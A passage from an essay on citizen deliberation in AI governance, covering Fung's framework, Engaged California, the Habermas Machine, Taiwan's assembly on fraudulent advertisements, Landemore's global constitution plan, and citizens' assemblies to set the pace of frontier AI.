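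Chicago goes further than the polls on the other two dimensions of the cube, which are how participants reach decisions and how much authority they have. Poll participants answer separately, whereas Chicago's residents had to agree on a plan with the police and shared control over it. Meta's participants gave advice, and the Norwegians lacked even an advisory role because no public body had asked for their opinion.

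Follow-up also matters. Chicago residents came back a month later and could ask an officer why nothing had happened. Stanford's calls with former participants restore contact, but they still give participants no way to make Meta answer for its decision.

By Fung's reasoning, advice may still be enough on some of these questions. A company may not know how often people want a reminder that they are talking to a machine, and it can learn this from a poll. Advice is less likely to be enough on the use of private conversations, because the company may gain from a practice its users dislike.

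### Engaged California

California has tried to make public deliberation a permanent part of government. Its programme, Engaged California, began in February 2025 with a discussion of the response to the Los Angeles fires (California Governor's Office, 2025).

In May 2026 California launched a round of Engaged California on AI's effects on the economy and workers. The California Courts Newsroom (2026) described it as the first statewide round, open to every resident. Residents would first submit their views. A smaller group, chosen to reflect the state's workforce, would then discuss those views and possible policies in live forums planned for later that summer. According to *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (California Governor's Office, 2026), the aim was to find agreement on actions for the government to consider and to deliver a final report.

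The state government had set up the programme without legislation, so lawmakers had no role in choosing its subjects or funding it. AB 2103, a bill by Assembly Member Jacqui Irwin, became law on 19 September 2026 and gave the programme a legal basis (CalMatters, *AB 2103*, 2026).

The California State Assembly's *AB 2103* (2026) summarises the April 2026 version of the bill, which was to take effect on 1 January 2027. That version placed the programme in the state's Office of Data and Innovation, required reports on its work and limited the role of outside funders. An Assembly committee described amendments that let lawmakers propose subjects but required the Secretary of Government Operations to approve them. The Senate amended the bill again in August, so some of these details may have changed.

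The recommendations were meant to "inform" government, and the April summary does not mention any duty to adopt them. On Fung's scale of authority, this is still advice, as in Meta's forums, but the two differ in who controls the process. Meta can end its forums at any time, while California would have to change a statute to abolish the programme, and voters can remove politicians who ignore its reports. The state can also turn a recommendation into a rule that applies to every company.

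### The objection from organised publics

Some critics argue that such reforms miss the main problem, because democracy depends on lasting organisations such as parties, unions, churches and patients' groups, where people work out what they want, bargain with their opponents and accept defeats because they expect another chance. They say that strangers who meet for a weekend do not build the loyalty these organisations do, and that nobody is left to press their case after they go home. They think engineers like minipublics because minipublics seem to offer democracy without a struggle for power.

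One of their examples is the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the early debate but came to share it with patients and donors' families. The debate lasted a decade and ended in a compromise that most participants could accept. Another example is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes churches, Islamic centres and childcare providers. Its members disagreed sharply over the Supreme Court's 2022 abortion ruling, but they stayed together and helped win a large package of social legislation the following year.

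The AI polls support part of this criticism. Participants in Meta's forums had no organisation of their own, and Meta alone decided what to do with their answers. But the critics' examples are successes, and they accept that many organised groups are weak and that some have helped to destroy democracies. Organisations also leave people out, whereas the Norwegian team found that young people and immigrants, who often vote less, were well represented in its deliberative polls without special recruitment.

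Defenders of minipublics can reply that a poll has a different purpose from a party or a union. It estimates what people would think if they had time to learn and listen, including people no organisation represents. Most chatbot users belong to no group that represents them as users. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* adds that well-designed, moderated discussion among people with different backgrounds appears to reduce polarisation, even on bitterly contested subjects. That evidence comes from face-to-face meetings, so it supports the online AI polls less directly.

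The critics accept that citizens' juries can be useful in a supporting role. Their remaining disagreement with supporters is over how a minipublic's conclusions gain influence over decisions. Fung and Wright's condition of roughly balanced power is relevant here, because they named unions and community organisations among the sources of that balance.

The condition suggests that minipublics on AI need organised allies. A consumer group could publicise the American participants' opposition to the secret use of conversations, campaign for a law or persuade customers to leave. The participants could not easily do any of this alone. In California, unions could press the state to act on the AI report because it concerns their members' jobs.

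Yet organised groups are rarely equal. A small privacy charity that negotiates with Meta for ten years may still lose every time, and a powerful union may defend its members' jobs at the expense of unemployed people. A random sample can show when the best-organised groups do not represent most of the public.

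## Fung's 2026 position and the proposals for AI assemblies

In May 2026 Fung and three co-authors released a chapter that treats AI partly as a tool for public deliberation. Flanigan, Foos and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, borrow from labour economics the method of breaking a job down into tasks. For each political task, they ask whether AI can replace the people who do it, help them do it better, or leave it unchanged.

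In political campaigns, AI speeds up the writing of material and can persuade people more effectively than traditional methods, which fits one premise of Fung's 2023 warning about Clogger. Election offices use AI little, and mostly for back-office work, because language models sometimes invent facts. Social movements use it to mobilise supporters in hostile environments.

### AI as a tool for deliberation

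The chapter's two pioneering examples for citizen deliberation are vTaiwan and the Habermas Machine. *Exploring Generative AI in vTaiwan* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes vTaiwan as a process for collecting public opinion, run by an open community of volunteers. Since 2016 it has dealt mainly with digital regulation, including online alcohol sales, the sharing economy and non-consensual pornography. By the end of 2023 its topics also included a basic law on AI.

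The Habermas Machine is a Google DeepMind system designed to write a statement that a whole group will endorse. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose theory of communication inspired it. Each member first writes down an opinion. The system drafts group statements from these opinions, the members criticise the draft, and the system revises it to maximise approval across the group. Tessler and colleagues trained it over several rounds on people's responses, partly using a reward model, which learns from people's ratings to score new statements.

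*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* reports as the main result that the system wrote high-quality statements of common ground between people who disagreed. That result is about the text, and a group could approve a machine's statement without exchanging any reasons. A system designed to win approval may also drift towards wording that nobody objects to, like the clauses on regular updating that were popular in OpenAI's grant programme.

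Taiwan used AI more sparingly in a 2024 assembly on fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI to impersonate real people. According to Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, the organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and chose 447 people who matched the population. Members sat at tables of ten, and an idea went forward only if the person proposing it could convince the other nine. A language model then combined the proposals from 44 rooms into one package, which 85 per cent of the members supported and the rest said they could live with. Tang says that several parties backed the package in the legislature and that impersonation advertisements fell by 94 per cent within a year. Tang helped to lead the effort and is not a neutral source, and the timing alone does not establish how much of the fall was due to the assembly.

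Flanigan and colleagues see a tension between AI's capacity to widen participation and the risk that it will concentrate control in platforms and other well-resourced actors. In an assembly, for example, whoever runs the model that summarises 44 rooms can influence which ideas survive, and members who see only the final package may not notice. The chapter concludes that the effect on democracy depends on regulation, competition, political leadership and how organisations adopt AI, as well as on what the technology can do.

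### What kind of AI to build

Two months later, on the Ash Center's weekly broadcast *Terms of Engagement*, Fung turned from how AI might serve democracy to who decides how AI develops. He hosts the broadcast with Stephen Richer, a former Arizona election official. Their guest was Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who has written a book on AI and democracy with Nathan Sanders.

Schneier wanted governments to reform the AI industry, resist harmful uses of AI, adopt responsible ones and repair democracy. Fung called this a good start and added that the biggest democratic decision might be "what kind of AI we want to build".

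Fung argued that the main American developers, among whom he named Sam Altman, Elon Musk and people at Google, are pursuing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He contrasted this with a more practical approach in China, where the aim might be to deliver a pizza ten minutes faster, though he admitted the comparison was not quite right. He argued that neither approach is inevitable, and that once people accept this, they can ask what the choices are and who gets to make them. He said the American public has little say over the answer.

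Opinion polls give this some support. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls in which between 55 and 77 per cent of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration has rejected a slowdown. The polls asked different questions, and none of them shows what people would want after studying the subject. Americans elect the officials who make AI policy, but they vote on AI together with every other issue, so an election is a poor way to choose between kinds of AI.

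Fung prefers AI that helps each person do what they already want to do, as a bicycle or a car does. He had been experimenting with small models that run on his laptop, mostly by having them program 1980s video games. Schneier offered a more public alternative, Apertus, a Swiss model that universities built with government money. Fung noted that it is far behind the most advanced models.

When Fung said that the public had no control over the choice, Schneier blamed money and political structure, not AI. Fung answered, "I think it's an imagination problem." Limits on political money and better voting systems would fix much of the problem if Schneier is right, but if Fung is right, a cleaner political system could still approve superintelligence by default because few people have imagined an alternative. Fung did not develop the point, and he acknowledged that the problem has many sides, so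 both explanations may be true.

Fung also did not name an institution that should make the choice. He came closest when he cited a historical pattern from *Power and Progress*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Early industrialisation brought injuries and child labour, and conditions improved only after society pushed back and demanded a share of the gains. Fung thought AI might follow the same course, which he called messy but more democratic in the long run. This is closer to the view of the critics who trust unions and other lasting organisations than to a plan for a minipublic. The "AI Impact Assembly" that circulates online under Fung's name comes from a machine-written imitation of his thinking.

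Fung explicitly excluded Apple from his criticism of the direction of American AI. A Harvard Kennedy School disclosure, which covers both paid and unpaid work, lists his consulting for Apple.

### Whether to build it at all

Fung's question assumes that some kind of AI will be built. In *AGI and Democracy*, an essay from Fung's own centre, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal argue that the public should first decide whether to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all. They define AGI as a computer system that can perform any human cognitive function at least as well as the median person. The essay has a cover date of March 2023 but discusses events of early 2024.

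Lazar and Pascal start from the idea that the people are sovereign in a democracy. AGI would change everyone's life more than any earlier invention, they argue, but the choice to build it is now made by a few people at a few companies, and no company board can represent everyone it affects. Safety rules are necessary but insufficient, because they assume that the public has already agreed to the project. Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning as evidence that societies can stop a technology if they want to.

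They also distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control. A company that invites public input still decides which questions to ask and where the answers count. When the public interest conflicts with the return on tens of billions of dollars, they expect financial interests to prevail. They would want strong democratic oversight and a well-funded public developer alongside the private ones if the public did choose AGI.

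Even a safe and obedient AGI would worry them, because citizens could lose control of government without any machine seizing it. If the AGI governed better than people do, officials would be tempted to let it enforce rules, then write them, and finally set society's priorities. Human supervision would not help much, because experience with automation shows that people are bad at stepping in at critical moments.

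The cloning example is the weakest part of the case. Cloning a person offered no government a military advantage and no company a large market, whereas AI could offer both. If one country voted against AGI, another might build it anyway. This does not refute the claim that the public is entitled to decide, but a national vote may not settle the matter.

### Landemore's three stages

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has gone further than Fung or Lazar and Pascal in specifying who should decide and how. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, which she wrote with Sorota and Tang in 2023, argues for sortition in governing AI. A 2024 article for Democracy Without Borders described an idea she had developed with the philosopher John Tasioulas, in which a global citizens' assembly would replace OpenAI's appointed directors or sit beside them. The assembly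 would give citizens real authority, but only over one company.

Her plan of August 2026 is global. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, would prefer a worldwide series of assemblies held in person, but fears there may be too little time. She therefore proposes three stages, each slower and more thorough than the one before:

1. **Consultation:** AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. Models combine the answers into a draft constitution within months.
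2. **Online deliberation:** Participants from around the world discuss the draft with one another in real time, with AI moderators, and correct it.
3. **Assemblies:** Countries and regions hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations, then ratifies, amends or replaces the text.

If AI advances too quickly for the later stages to take place, the world will at least have the first draft. Landemore argues that only AI companies can reach so many people at once, since ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users in February 2026.

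Relying on the companies is also the plan's greatest weakness. Landemore advised OpenAI's 2023 grant programme and says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. She acknowledges that chatbot users may not represent humanity, and cites *The Economist*'s finding that AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. Several models could check one another's summaries, and the results could be reported by region, but a few laboratories would still control all the models, which is the concentration of control that worries Flanigan and colleagues.

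Landemore replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected the exclusion. The comparison is less reassuring than she intends, because women had to fight for decades to be included. People without internet access could be similarly excluded if the later stages never happen.

The finished constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. She admits that many countries that signed the Declaration violate it daily. States and companies that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or favourable supplies of chips. But only governments and companies can impose such penalties, so the plan depends on some of the parties it is meant to restrain.

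The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to become part of international AI governance. In July 2026, it published recommendations for the next UN dialogue on the subject.

### An assembly to set the pace

By September the debate had moved to the narrower and more urgent question of how fast AI development should go. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Altman and Musk agreed within hours. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that agreement among executives is not enough. The companies are racing one another, and so are the United States and China. American companies and officials cite the race with China as their main argument against binding regulation.

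Landemore and Tang think both races resemble the stag hunt from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers the stag and goes after a hare only for fear that the others will do so first. Here the stag is a shared slowdown and the hare is a temporary lead.

Some invented numbers show how the argument works. The table gives the value of each outcome to one developer.

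| Developer's choice | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If the chance that the rival slows down is *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 2 + *p*, so slowing down is better when *p* is above two-thirds. The developer needs good evidence about what its rival is doing, but nobody has to force the developer to cooperate.

Landemore and Tang say that this evidence requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators inspect their systems from within. But a rival has little reason to trust evaluators whom the laboratories bring in and who use the laboratories' own definitions of danger. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the laboratories and national governments.

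The proposal depends on the race being a stag hunt. Suppose that racing while the rival slows down is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, and trustworthy evidence doesn't change that. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which calls for penalties or a binding treaty. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins," quoted by Hendrix, suggests that he sees the contest this way. An assembly might persuade voters that he is wrong, but it could not reassure a government that wants to win more than it wants a shared slowdown.

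### What an assembly could decide

Even a trusted assembly would face practical objections. Its members are not engineers, some of the relevant information is secret or dangerous, and deliberation takes weeks or months while an AI system can cause harm in hours. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* answers these objections by dividing the work into four tasks.

The first task is to decide what society values and how much risk it will accept, which suits an assembly because the question is ethical and there is time to discuss it. The second is to find out what went wrong in a technical incident. Specialists should do this because it requires speed, expert knowledge and information that may be unsafe to share. The third is to respond to an emergency. Officials have to act, but an assembly can set limits on their powers beforehand. The fourth is to judge afterwards whether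 the officials acted legitimately, which also suits an assembly.

For example, an assembly might decide that a regulator may suspend an AI model for thirty days after a serious break-in to an outside computer system, but must publish its reasons. After a break-in, engineers trace the cause and the regulator decides whether to suspend the model. Some months later, an assembly examines whether the regulator stayed within those limits.

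This division deals well with the objection about speed, provided the assembly meets often enough to keep its rules up to date. It deals less well with expertise, because citizens can say how much risk they will accept but rely on experts to estimate it, and experts disagree widely about advanced AI. Whoever chooses the experts could influence the assembly's conclusions, so the assembly would need advisers with opposing views and the power to call its own witnesses.

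Secrecy is an even harder problem, because an assembly cannot judge whether officials acted properly without knowing what they knew. If a company or security agency decides which records the assembly sees, the assembly may simply repeat the official account. Independent evaluators could prepare a version of the records that is safe to share, but members would then have to trust the evaluators, which is the difficulty Landemore and Tang identified.

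Some evidence suggests that ordinary residents can handle questions about local uses of AI. In 2026 Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, brought together 40 randomly chosen residents over three weekends to discuss how local government should use the technology. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, they considered bias, accuracy and the environmental cost of data centres, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. The county can act on such advice because it controls its own use of AI, but no single government controls the pace of AI development worldwide.

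Fung's earlier work is most useful on whether an assembly's decisions should be binding, although he has not applied it to these plans. By his reasoning, a global assembly with only moral authority would probably fail to slow down companies and governments in a race, because they benefit from ignoring advice. But he would not empower a group with no legitimate claim to decide, and Lafont's objection to empowering small random samples would apply especially to a few hundred people who spoke for the whole world.

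A national assembly could avoid part of this problem. A legislature could promise in advance to vote on the assembly's recommendations by a fixed date, or put them to a referendum, as British Columbia did with electoral reform. Elected politicians or voters would then have to make the final decision in public. This could bind the companies in one country, but an international slowdown would still need an agreement between governments.
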